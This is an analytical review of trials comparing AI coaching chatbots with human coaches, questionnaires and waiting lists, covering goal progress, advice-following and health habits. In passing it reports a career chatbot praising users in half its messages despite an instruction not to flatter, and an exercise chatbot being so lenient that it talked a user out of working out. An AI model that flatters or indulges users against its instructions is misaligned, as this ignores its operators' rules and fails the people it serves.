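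The waiting-list group received human coaching in June, and its members' ratings of success on their first goal then improved significantly. In early July, the chatbot group still showed no significant improvement on any measure, even though four of its members had asked for a human coach and received one in June.

Commercial and professional interests could have biased the results in either direction. Terblanche develops AI and has a commercial interest in the chatbot, so the disappointing result is easier to believe than a flattering one would be. De Haan works at the Ashridge Centre for Coaching, whose accreditation was one of those that qualified coaches to take part. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. Terblanche and De Haan also worked on the two Vici papers, and De Haan co-wrote the meta-analysis of human coaching, so the main trials and the benchmark all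 come from a small group of researchers.

### What the chatbot's result rules out

It would be easy to read this trial as proof that the chatbot did not work. But the uncertainty around its effect on the first goal is large. There were 39 people on the waiting list and 37 in the chatbot group, so the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to stray by chance, is approximately:

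√((39 + 37) / (39 × 37) + 0.20² / (2 × (39 + 37))) ≈ 0.23

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.23 ≈ −0.25 to 0.65

The data are therefore compatible with the chatbot doing slight harm, having no effect, or helping about as much as the human coaches did. The trial would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.20.

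Such a small effect could still be worthwhile. Terblanche and colleagues put the average fee for executive coaching in the United States at $300 an hour, so four sessions would cost $1,200. They also report that fewer than 2,000 of the International Coaching Federation's 42,786 members worked in Africa in 2020. Most people who consider an AI coach are not choosing between it and a professional, so the comparison with no coaching matters more to them, and this trial did not settle it.

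The trial is also weaker evidence of a difference between the human coaches and the chatbot than its abstract suggests. De Haan and colleagues tested each against the waiting list but report no test of the two against each other. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The published averages allow a rough version of the missing test, assuming scores were about equally spread out in all the groups. The human coaches' advantage over the chatbot comes to about 0.4 on the first goal (confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.9) and 0.5 on the second (about 0 to 1). The human coaches probably did better than this chatbot, but how much better is very uncertain.

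### Low use

Twelve of the managers assigned to the chatbot, a third of that group, made no real use of it, whereas only one of the 38 assigned to a human coach failed to take up the coaching. The average was about five chatbot sessions of 18 minutes each, or roughly an hour and a half over the month instead of the intended four hours.

Low use probably explains some of the gap. Excluding non-users doubled the chatbot's effect on the first goal but raised it only from 0.22 to 0.25 on the second. It also slightly raised the effects of human coaching, to 0.70 and 0.83. Among managers in the chatbot group, time spent using it was unrelated to success on either goal. This fits the finding that extra sessions add little to human coaching, and suggests that longer chats with the same software would not have closed the gap.

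It is also unclear whether low use excuses the chatbot's results. A human coach expects the client at a fixed time and notices if the client doesn't appear. People in the chatbot group received reminders but had no one waiting for them. If people turn up for a person but ignore a program, then getting them to turn up is part of what the human coach contributes, as Mohr's model of supportive accountability would predict.

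The short duration of the managers' trial is a weaker explanation, because its human coaches produced a clear effect in the same four weeks. A chatbot might still need longer than a person to show a benefit, especially if it mainly helps people keep going after their early enthusiasm has faded. Vici's users were slightly behind the control group after one month, so a trial of that length would have found no benefit.

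### Disappointment at getting an AI

The managers had volunteered for free coaching and knew that some colleagues would get an experienced professional. Those who got a chatbot may have been disappointed, and so may have tried less hard or given more negative ratings. In that case the trial would underestimate how much the chatbot could help people who had chosen it.

One experiment isolated the effect of believing that the coach is an AI. Barger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, gave 52 graduate students at an American university a single one-hour coaching session on Zoom. Half saw and heard their coach as usual. The other half believed they were talking to an AI, because software replaced the coach's face with a moving cartoon-like avatar and made the voice slightly robotic. The same five professional coaches ran the sessions for both groups. Researchers call an experiment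 in which a hidden human plays the part of a machine a Wizard of Oz design.

The disguise generally convinced students in the avatar group that they had met an AI. The coaches could not see or hear it, and they guessed which group they were in during only four of the sessions.

Afterwards the students rated their relationship with the coach out of 84. The undisguised coaches averaged 74.5 and the supposed AI 72.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Barger's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Coaches* (2024), adds a control group, for a total of 81 students, and measures progress on a personal goal. Both coached groups made significantly more progress than the control group, and students did not rate the undisguised coaches higher than the supposed AI for goal achievement or the value of the session.

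De Haan and colleagues take this as evidence that disappointment did not cause their result. It does suggest that labelling a coach "AI" does little harm if the coaching is good. But the experiment was small. Barger calculated that it needed 102 participants to detect a medium-sized difference in the relationship, and the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.7 for the undisguised coaches.

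The students' situation also differed from the managers'. The students took part in spring 2023, at the height of excitement about ChatGPT, and some told Barger they became more open to the session when they learned their coach would be an AI. The managers had signed up for coaching and then received a text chatbot. They may have been disappointed more by the conversations than by the AI label.

### The working relationship

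Many coaches would say that the chatbot failed because it could not form a relationship with the client. Researchers call this relationship the working alliance. It consists of agreement on the goals, agreement on what to do in the sessions, and a personal bond. Researchers measure it by asking clients to rate statements such as "I believe my coach is genuinely concerned for my welfare".

Barger cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies, covering 3,563 coaching relationships, in which clients who reported a better alliance also had better results. The alliance may not have caused those results. Other studies suggest that alliance scores partly reflect how easily the client forms good relationships in general, and people who get on well with others may find many goals easier. Clients who are making progress may also think better of their coach.

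In the managers' trial, alliance scores were much higher with a human coach, averaging 66.9 against 40.1 in the chatbot group. Managers who had used the chatbot averaged 43.1. People on the waiting list, who had no coach to rate, averaged 34.9.

De Haan and colleagues found that alliance predicted success on the first goal, and they regard this as confirmation that the relationship is an active ingredient. But their analysis combined all three groups. Each extra point of alliance went with 0.005 more success, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alliance was 32 points higher in the human-coached group than on the waiting list, which corresponds to 0.16 more success, the entire difference between those groups. The result may therefore reflect only the already known finding that people with human coaches did better. To show that the relationship mattered, the researchers would need to find that managers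 with a stronger alliance did better than others with the same kind of coach.

Barger's results weaken the argument that only a visible human can create an alliance. Students gave a supposed machine nearly the same high rating as a person. Several said they felt safer with it than with their previous human coach, because they did not worry about being judged. An experienced coach chose every word the avatar said, which was not true of the managers' chatbot. On this evidence, an AI coach that conducted a conversation equally well could probably form a similar alliance, at least for an hour. It is unclear whether the alliance would last once the client learned more about the software or noticed that it had forgotten something important.

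An alliance may also matter less with software. Barger describes a study in which employees used the mental-health chatbot Wysa for eight weeks. They formed no real alliance with it and did not seem to mind, yet most became more resilient, though the study did not show whether the chatbot was the cause. Vici's users also made progress with a script that offered little companionship.

In the managers' trial, the human coaches spoke on video and the chatbot sent text messages, so the medium differed as well as the coach. Coaching at Work's *meta analysis coaching hits goals in workplace* (2023) reports a review that found no difference in effectiveness between virtual and face-to-face human coaching, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the trial's result. But people on a video call can still see and hear each other, and typing on a phone may be a worse way to think through a problem, whether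 the coach is a person or a chatbot.

### Human and AI coaches in the same medium

An experiment on procrastination avoided this difference by having both the AI and the human helpers work through chat. In *Generative AI versus human conversational agent for reducing procrastination*, Hennemann, Fähnrich and colleagues (2025) assigned 62 university students to three sessions with either ChatGPT-4 or a person. The sessions used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The students rated their own procrastination before and after the sessions and again six months later.

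The two groups did not differ significantly in how their procrastination changed (p = 0.117). Students in both groups also gave similar ratings to the features that different kinds of therapy share, and those ratings did not explain who improved. These results look better for AI than those of the managers' trial. A system that writes all its own replies may do better than a script with generated questions, or human coaches may lose some of their advantage when they can only type.

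But a trial of 62 people could easily miss a real difference. The estimated difference between the groups' changes over time (partial eta squared) was 0.05. The equivalent figure in the Vici trial was only 0.031, but it was highly significant because that trial had far more participants and more surveys. The smaller trial also had no untreated group, so it cannot show that either kind of chat reduced procrastination. Unwanted effects were reported by 43.1 per cent of its participants, with no significant difference between the groups. Trials of coaching seldom report such effects, so it is hard to tell whether this rate is unusual.

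### Newer models

The chatbot in the managers' trial is old by the standards of late 2026. De Haan and colleagues describe chatbots as superficial and forgetful, but today's models handle long conversations far better than those of May 2024. That improvement is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current AI coaches, but it doesn't show that they match human coaches, because better conversation would not necessarily get people to open the app.

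Research on later chatbots has not yet tested that comparison. Lekay and Terblanche (2026), in *A pilot study on the role of artificial intelligence coaching in support*, interviewed ten people in South African asset management who had used a WhatsApp coach for four weeks. The coach combined a script with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Participants liked being able to get help during stressful moments and said the coach made them reflect and feel accountable. They missed the empathy and deeper insight they associated with human coaches. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show whether anyone made more progress than they would have alone. Terblanche was also again studying a kind of tool he develops.

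The chatbot for career goals that beat no support by 0.33 ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Its trial was several times larger than the managers' trial but included no human coaches. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either a professional coach or an AI coach built on one of the leading models of 2026.

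## Trials against a written exercise or a neutral conversation

People who talk to a chatbot about their goals also spend time thinking about them, which they could do by writing on their own. To find out what the AI's conversation adds, researchers have compared it with a written exercise or with a chat about something else.

### A career coach and a questionnaire

In their trial of career goals, Schimpf and colleagues compared a chatbot called Leon with a written reflection questionnaire and with no support. Leon asked people about their work so far, the activities that gave them energy and their priorities, then helped them word three goals for the coming month. Conversations averaged 22 minutes and 49 messages. People given the questionnaire answered five written prompts on much the same topics, and checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. The group without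 support just typed in their goals.

The chatbot and questionnaire groups felt about equally guided through a structured reflection (4.45 and 4.13 out of 7), but the chatbot group was much more likely to see the process as a two-way conversation (5.07 and 1.97). Comparing the groups therefore comes close to isolating the effect of conversation.

| Average result | No support | Questionnaire | Leon |
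|---|---|---|---|
| Goal progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Goal specificity (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Self-concordance (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Willingness to recommend the tool (0 to 10) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 6.83 |

Leon beat no support by an effect size of 0.33, but it beat the questionnaire by only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The questionnaire beat no support by 0.24, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). On average, Leon beat no support by 0.43 points and the questionnaire beat it by 0.32, about three-quarters as much.

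The 95 per cent confidence interval for Leon's advantage runs from about −0.19 to 0.35, so the result doesn't prove that the questionnaire was as good as Leon. Leon may have been slightly worse than the questionnaire, or may have beaten it by as much as it beat no support. A trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.08, though few users would notice a benefit that small.

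### People who quit the questionnaire

Dropout may have made the questionnaire look better than it was, because 53 people quit that group during the first session and those who stayed may have been unusually keen. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About three-quarters of the people who completed the first session reached the final analysis, so roughly 40 of the 53 might have done so. Suppose those 40 had gained nothing from the questionnaire and averaged 3.02, like the group without support. The average for the questionnaire group would then be:

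(111 × 3.34 + 40 × 3.02) / 151 ≈ 3.26

Leon's advantage would rise from 0.11 points to 0.19, an effect size of about 0.14, so dropout probably did not hide a large benefit unless the people who quit would have done much worse than people with no support.

Dropout also matters in its own right, because a worksheet doesn't help people who abandon it. Leon's users had no minimum time but stayed for 22 minutes on average, and they were more willing than the questionnaire group to recommend the tool. But the researchers added the 20-minute minimum themselves, and an ordinary worksheet doesn't have one.

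### What the conversation changed

Leon had a large effect on how people worded their goals. Schimpf and colleagues had a language model score each goal from 0 to 2 on its time frame and again on how measurable it was, without telling the model which group the goal came from. For example, "find a new job" scores a total of 1, and "submit 12 applications by the end of January" scores 4. The average total was below 1 in both comparison groups.

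More specific goals did not bring much more progress. The correlation between specificity and progress was 0.14, and specificity did not reliably predict progress after controlling for accountability, self-concordance and group. The questionnaire group's goals were hardly more specific than those of people without support, yet the group made nearly as much progress as Leon's users. This is a problem for coaching products that treat a well-formed SMART goal as their main achievement, though two weeks may be too short for vague goals to hinder progress.

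Of the 105 people without support, 24 wrote down no goals, compared with 7 of the 111 in the questionnaire group and none of Leon's 107 users. Part of Leon's advantage over no support may therefore come from making sure people wrote something down.

Leon's users also set more goals outside work, most often about fitness and health, personal finance or leisure. About 65 per cent of them set at least one, compared with 27 per cent of people without support and 23 per cent of the questionnaire group. Leon was instructed to coach people on their careers but to follow their lead if something else mattered more. The trial did not address whether this freed people to pursue what they cared about or steered them away from what they came for.

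This shift makes progress harder to compare, since the groups were partly pursuing different goals. People may see results from going to the gym within two weeks, but they rarely get a promotion that quickly. But among Leon's users, those with at least one non-career goal made about as much progress (3.42) as those with only career goals (3.51).

Self-concordance, the extent to which people pursue goals out of interest and conviction, did not differ reliably between the groups. Leon's users with non-career goals scored higher on it than those with only career goals (2.39 against 1.37). But they had chosen those goals themselves, and in the group without support, people with only career goals scored higher. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the conversation had little room to improve self-concordance because everyone in the trial chose their own goals.

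### Does accountability explain the progress?

Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did (d = 0.43) or no support did (d = 0.68). Leon users' average rating was about 3.95 out of 7 at first, just below the midpoint, and fell to 3.32 after two weeks. By then the questionnaire group averaged 3.18, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

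Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is the clearest thing Leon adds to written reflection. They rely on a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that works through some intermediate change and a part that doesn't. The first step is to estimate how much Leon changed accountability. On average, its users felt 0.509 points more accountable than the questionnaire group. The second step is to estimate how accountability relates to progress among people who used the same tool. Each extra point went with 0.290 more progress. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

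0.509 × 0.290 ≈ 0.148

The confidence interval for this figure runs from 0.04 to 0.31, so it is statistically significant. The part of Leon's effect that did not work through accountability or self-concordance is called the direct effect. Self-concordance contributed almost nothing, which leaves:

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

0.11 ≈ 0.15 − 0.03

An indirect effect can be significant when the total effect isn't if a treatment helps in one way and hinders in another, so that the two cancel out. It can also happen when researchers can estimate each step more precisely than the overall difference. The direct effect here is close to zero, which favours the second explanation, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.33, so a drawback that offsets the benefit remains possible. Either way, the significant indirect effect does not show that Leon's users made more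 progress than the questionnaire group.

A more serious problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the tool but not the feeling of accountability. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also make more progress, whatever tool they use. People who give generous ratings would score high on both measures too. In the whole sample, accountability had a correlation of 0.19 with progress. Willingness to recommend the tool had a correlation of 0.50 with accountability and 0.30 with progress. Holding willingness to recommend constant, the correlation between accountability and progress almost disappears:

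(0.19 − 0.50 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.05

This calculation combines all three groups, and it may remove a real effect if people liked a tool because it made them feel accountable. Still, it shows that little of the link between accountability and progress is separate from general approval of the tool.

The comparison with no support also casts doubt on accountability as the explanation. Leon increased accountability most in that comparison, and its users clearly made more progress. But accountability explained very little of that difference, since the direct effect was 0.39 out of a total of 0.43. The evidence for accountability is therefore strongest in the comparison where Leon's users did not clearly make more progress.

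An exploratory version of the analysis added goal specificity and found indirect effects of 0.14 through accountability and 0.27 through specificity. Their sum, 0.41, is nearly four times the total difference between Leon and the questionnaire. Either the conversation had some drawback that cancelled most of its benefits, or accountability and specificity caused less of the progress than the analysis suggests. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly choosing whose progress it will ask about later.

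### Better goals and weaker intentions

An earlier experiment suggests what the drawback might be. In December 2024, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, had 543 adults in the UK each set one personal goal and make an if-then plan with one of five chatbots. The simplest was in effect a form in a chat window that explained what makes a good goal and plan, then let people type their own. The second led them through the task with a fixed script. The other three added GPT-4o to suggest examples, give feedback on whatever was missing, or do both.

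| Average result | Form | Script | Script and suggestions | Script and feedback | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity (0 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Plan quality (0 to 4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Goal difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Commitment to the goal (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act (1 to 7) | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

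Feedback helped most. If someone planned to act "this evening", the chatbot pointed out that the cue was vague and asked for a more specific one. Suggestions added nothing on their own. About half of the improvement in plans came from the script alone, which needs no language model. None of the chatbots led people to set goals they found harder, although under goal-setting theory goals should be difficult as well as specific.

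People's intention to act was lower with the full chatbot than with the form, with an effect size of about −0.53 calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. It is less clear whether the full chatbot also lowered commitment. Average commitment was 0.26 points lower than with the form, but the paper's mediation analysis puts the difference at only 0.10, which is not statistically significant. In that analysis, the full chatbot felt more like a human presence, which went with higher commitment, but something else about it lowered commitment by more.

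Schimpf and colleagues suggest that spelling out a goal may make people more aware of the effort involved, or that a chatbot's persistent questions may make the goal feel less like their own. If people saw the effort more realistically, some may have had good reason for their weaker intentions. The experiment ended once people had set their goals, so it did not test whether weaker intentions led to less action. In Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, behaviour changed by a little over half as much as intentions. At that rate, a fall of 0.53 in intention would reduce action by about 0.29, which is roughly what if-then plans add to behaviour on average, so the effects of better plans and weaker intentions might cancel out. In the later trial, Leon's users were no less committed than the other groups, so a chatbot can apparently improve goals without weakening commitment.

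The disadvantage is much larger when the AI writes the goals itself. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals themselves. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word. The AI's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 on the SMART criteria, compared with 3.70 for people's own goals. But people who wrote their own goals were more committed to them (6.05 against 4.53 out of 7). Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of them said they had acted on at least two of their goals, compared with 46.6 per cent of people with AI goals.

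In this experiment the written exercise clearly beat the AI, but people could not edit or reject the AI's goals, whereas Leon's users worked out their goals in conversation. The result is stronger evidence against asking ChatGPT for a list of resolutions and copying it out than against coaching by chatbot.

### A conversation that left people less decided

A coaching conversation can also unsettle people. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in an online form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online.

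In the larger study, people who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form. They also had a slightly weaker sense that their lives had purpose and meaning. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. That could be good for a student who had settled on law to please a parent, but bad for someone who had joined the programme to make up their mind.

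To find out why, Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 messages from the two studies. The form asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. Those who faced the most demands to decide reported the most doubt at the end. The demands may have caused the doubt, or doubtful people may have hesitated more and so received more demands. The chatbot was instructed not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its messages. The praise had no detectable link with any outcome.

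### Personal advice and chat about hobbies

Many people want advice from a general chatbot, and a questionnaire is a poor comparison because it offers no advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, used a conversation about hobbies as the comparison instead. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned people to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

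Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and a ninth discussed a hobby or interest. Across the eight groups, the researchers tested every combination of three variations in the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice, and whether they included personal details such as age and questionnaire answers.

Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of the participants returned. In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Including personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The other instructions made no reliable difference.

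GPT-4o also gave advice to the hobby group, and most of them said they had followed it. Much of the 75.6 per cent may therefore reflect people's general readiness to try a chatbot's suggestions, or to say they had. The trial had no group that received advice from a person or a leaflet, so it can't show that people follow AI more readily than other sources.

People did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consequential the main advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60 per cent of people given advice it rated high-stakes or very high-stakes said they had followed it. Among people who described their own problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice, the lowest share for any level of severity. Most people raised fairly low-stakes problems, so the figures for high-stakes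 advice rest on fewer conversations. People also influenced the advice they got by what they chose to say, so someone already planning to leave a job may have prompted advice to leave.

The advice did not improve people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other aspects of well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group (−0.09), perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as is usual for such scores, the trial rules out all but a tiny average benefit.

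People who said they had followed the advice did report better well-being than those who hadn't. But this was just as true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so the advice itself may have had no effect.

### What "following advice" can mean

The trial relied on people's own accounts of what they did. Someone who had already planned to update their CV could truthfully say they had followed advice to do so. Others may have wanted to please the researchers, or misremembered a conversation from three weeks earlier. These problems affect the hobby group as well, so they weaken the 75.6 per cent figure more than the 16-point difference between the groups. That difference could still be overstated if people found it more embarrassing to admit ignoring advice about their health than advice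 about a hobby.

Well-being is also a different outcome from goal attainment. A person who followed advice to apply for jobs might be closer to a new job three weeks later but no happier. Participants in the trial were not asked to set goals or rate their progress, so it provides little evidence on whether the advice helped them make progress towards their goals.

A single conversation also falls short of coaching, because GPT-4o never followed up on participants' progress. Theories of monitoring and accountability predict that much of a coach's value comes from following up. Repeated conversations could have helped more, or could have exposed people to more bad advice. The researchers also used a filter to remove harmful replies before anyone saw them. A later check judged 0.09 per cent of the model's messages potentially harmful, so the filter was rarely needed. Without it, about 1 per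 cent of participants would have seen at least one such message.

### A well-being app and a waiting list

Flourish is a mobile app for people who want to look after their mental health before problems develop. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, discusses it and recommends an activity such as writing in a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The app also awards badges and sends a weekly report. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the app on 486 students at three American institutions in autumn 2024. As in Leon's trial, people had time to act on what they had discussed, but this one compared the app only with a waiting list.

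After six weeks, students with the app had more positive emotions than students on the waiting list (d = 0.33). They also improved more on loneliness, belonging and resilience, and did not show the waiting-list group's declines in mindfulness and general flourishing. All of these differences were small. Depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in academic ability did not change reliably.

The evidence for each benefit is fairly weak. The tests of whether the two groups changed differently over time gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 for the outcomes that improved. With eight main outcomes, a strict correction for repeated testing would require a p-value below about 0.006, and none of the outcomes met that threshold. However, seven of the eight outcomes favoured the app, and the eighth, negative emotions, showed almost no difference. That pattern would be less likely if the app had no effect.

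Three of the six researchers had financial ties to the company that makes Flourish. Cachia and Zhao work for it and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. Commercial interest could still have influenced the choice of a waiting list as the comparison, since an app is most likely to show a benefit against that kind of control group.

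The students reported their own use of the app, so it's also uncertain how much they used it. Cachia and colleagues give an average of 3.49 days a week, but their figures for each fortnight work out at about 2.6. Only 43 per cent of the students with the app used it at least twice a week throughout, as the researchers had asked. Low use would make the app's benefits smaller than keen users might get, so the positive result is somewhat more surprising.

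Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. They point out that 58 per cent of students spontaneously described improvements in their well-being. But those students knew they were testing a well-being app, so their comments don't show how much of the improvement came from the app rather than from their expectations.

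### How the comparison shapes the verdict

The Flourish trial looks like a success and the advice trial like a failure, although both used GPT-4o and both measured well-being. The Leon trial shows how the choice of control group could produce opposite verdicts on the same software. If Schimpf and colleagues had left out the questionnaire group, they would have reported that an AI coach improved goal progress. If they had left out the group without support, they would have reported that it made no significant difference. Both statements are true, because Leon's advantage over no support has two parts:

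| Comparison | Difference in progress (points) |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire over no support | 0.32 |
| Leon over the questionnaire | 0.11 |
| Leon over no support | 0.43 |

A trial that compares an app with a waiting list measures the app's total benefit, including any part that a simpler exercise could also provide. If a paper diary with two entries a week had given students three-quarters of the benefit they got from Flourish, the same share that the questionnaire achieved in Leon's trial, the app's own effect on positive emotions would be about 0.08 instead of 0.33. A trial of 486 students would almost certainly fail to detect an effect that small. Nobody in the Flourish trial kept a diary as a comparison, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

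The programs' length and content may also help explain the different results. Flourish's users had six weeks of conversations and activities, while participants in the advice trial had a single chat. Flourish also prompts students to talk to other people, which could reduce loneliness in a way that discussing their problems would not. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test Flourish against both a waiting list and a diary, or repeat the advice trial with weekly conversations and add a group that had no conversations.

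Active controls can also mislead. When two groups do equally well, both activities may have worked, or neither may have. The advice trial could not distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group without a conversation. Its hobby group also received 20 minutes of friendly attention from GPT-4o, along with some advice, so the trial tested the value of discussing a personal problem with an AI, not the value of talking to an AI at all. The fact sheet given to Vici's control group, by contrast, takes a few minutes to read and requires no reflection, so Vici's advantage over it may be weak evidence of what a chatbot adds to a serious written exercise.

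The most relevant comparison depends on what a person would otherwise do. Leon's effect of 0.33 over no support is a reasonable guide for someone who would never fill in a worksheet, but the 0.08 is more relevant to someone who already writes in a journal every Sunday. A university deciding which tool to offer needs both figures, as well as the number of students who would finish each one without being paid to take part.

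## Trials on exercise, weight and other health habits

Trials of health habits can use step counts, body weight and blood tests, whereas the trials of career and study goals relied mostly on self-ratings. The health trials also include large tests of adaptive reminders.

### A chatbot in an exercise app

In May and June 2025, Jörke and colleagues tested their exercise app, Bloom, for four weeks with 54 adults who owned an Apple Watch and had low or moderate activity levels. Two others dropped out in the first week. The full app, which 26 people received, included a chatbot called Beebo that discussed their goals, drew up weekly plans and changed the plans on request. The other 28 got a version without the language model, in which they typed answers to the same reflective questions, chose activities from a menu and received templated notifications. In both versions, a garden on the phone's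 lock screen grew as the user completed the week's plan. The comparison therefore isolates what the language model added to a good conventional app.

Both groups became more active. On average, people took 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who exercised for at least 150 minutes a week rose from 36 to 72 per cent. But the language model had no detectable benefit. Daily steps rose by 692 less with Beebo than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is about −1,540 to +155 steps. For exercise time, the interval runs from about 12 minutes a day less to 8 minutes more, so the trial may have missed a worthwhile benefit.

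The Beebo group also seemed to sustain its activity better over the four weeks, after a smaller initial rise. This pattern was statistically uncertain too, and the researchers did not measure activity after the study ended.

The rise in both groups is hard to interpret because everyone had some version of the app. Participants also received between $126 and $250, knew that researchers could see their watch data, and had volunteered for an exercise study in late spring.

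Jörke and colleagues used five-point scales to measure how much people enjoyed exercise and how strongly they believed their activity was good for them. They report that this belief rose by 1.2 points with the chatbot and 0.8 without it. Enjoyment rose by 0.3 points with the chatbot and 0.2 without it, a tiny difference. The researchers did not test either difference for statistical significance.

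Interviews provide more support for a change in attitude. Several people said that Beebo let them go at their own pace, and that moving or shortening a workout kept them from skipping it. They also felt more involved in choosing their plans. Others found the chatbot too lenient, including one who said it "was talking me out of doing the work". Participants in both groups said the plans, garden and notifications did more to keep them accountable than the chat did.

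### An app against human coaches for diabetes prevention

A much longer trial compared an automated app with human coaches for a year. Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, studied 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. They randomly referred 183 people to an app called Sweetch and 185 to remote group programmes run by human coaches. The groups met weekly for 16 sessions, then every two to four weeks. The researchers did not encourage anyone to take part after the referral, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

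Sweetch comes with a digital scale and tracks weight and exercise. Instead of conversing with users, it sends them notifications that an algorithm adapts to their location, calendar, movement and past behaviour.

The main measure of success was a benchmark that people could meet by losing weight, by combining a smaller weight loss with regular exercise, or by lowering their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, gives the separate results:

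| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Met the benchmark at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. They ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, so the app met that standard. But a true shortfall of 8 points would still mean about a quarter fewer people met the benchmark.

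The Sweetch trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have met the benchmark anyway, but another trial suggests the number could be substantial. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, an automated programme of e-mails and weekly goals that researchers compared with usual care for six months. Average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. A drop of 0.2 was enough to meet the Sweetch benchmark, so some people in that trial would probably have met it without their app or coach.

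There is also little sign that the app made people more active. At 12 months, the median was 210 minutes of exercise a week in the app group and 174 in the human-coached group. But *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports a starting median of 250 minutes among the 151 app users analysed, so more than half of them already exceeded the 150-minute target before using the app.

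The app's clearest advantage was that more people used it. App users typically started 11 days after referral, compared with 26 days for the human programmes, which had fixed meeting times. More people started and completed the app programme than the human ones, but no more met the benchmark, so the app may have helped each participant slightly less.

People liked the human coaches better. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that 46.5 per cent of the app group would have preferred a human coach, and 31.5 per cent of the human-coached group would have preferred the app. The human programmes also gave people a group to talk to, which may explain some of the difference.

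It is unclear how much the AI contributed. Lalani and colleagues asked 128 app users which features had helped them reach their goals. The scale was chosen by 50 per cent, weight tracking by 47 per cent, and notifications, the app's main use of AI, by 29 per cent. The app's results could have come largely from a scale and an activity log, which fits the evidence that monitoring progress helps people reach their goals. However, people may not notice when a notification influences them, so the survey doesn't prove that the notifications failed.

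### How adaptive reminders work

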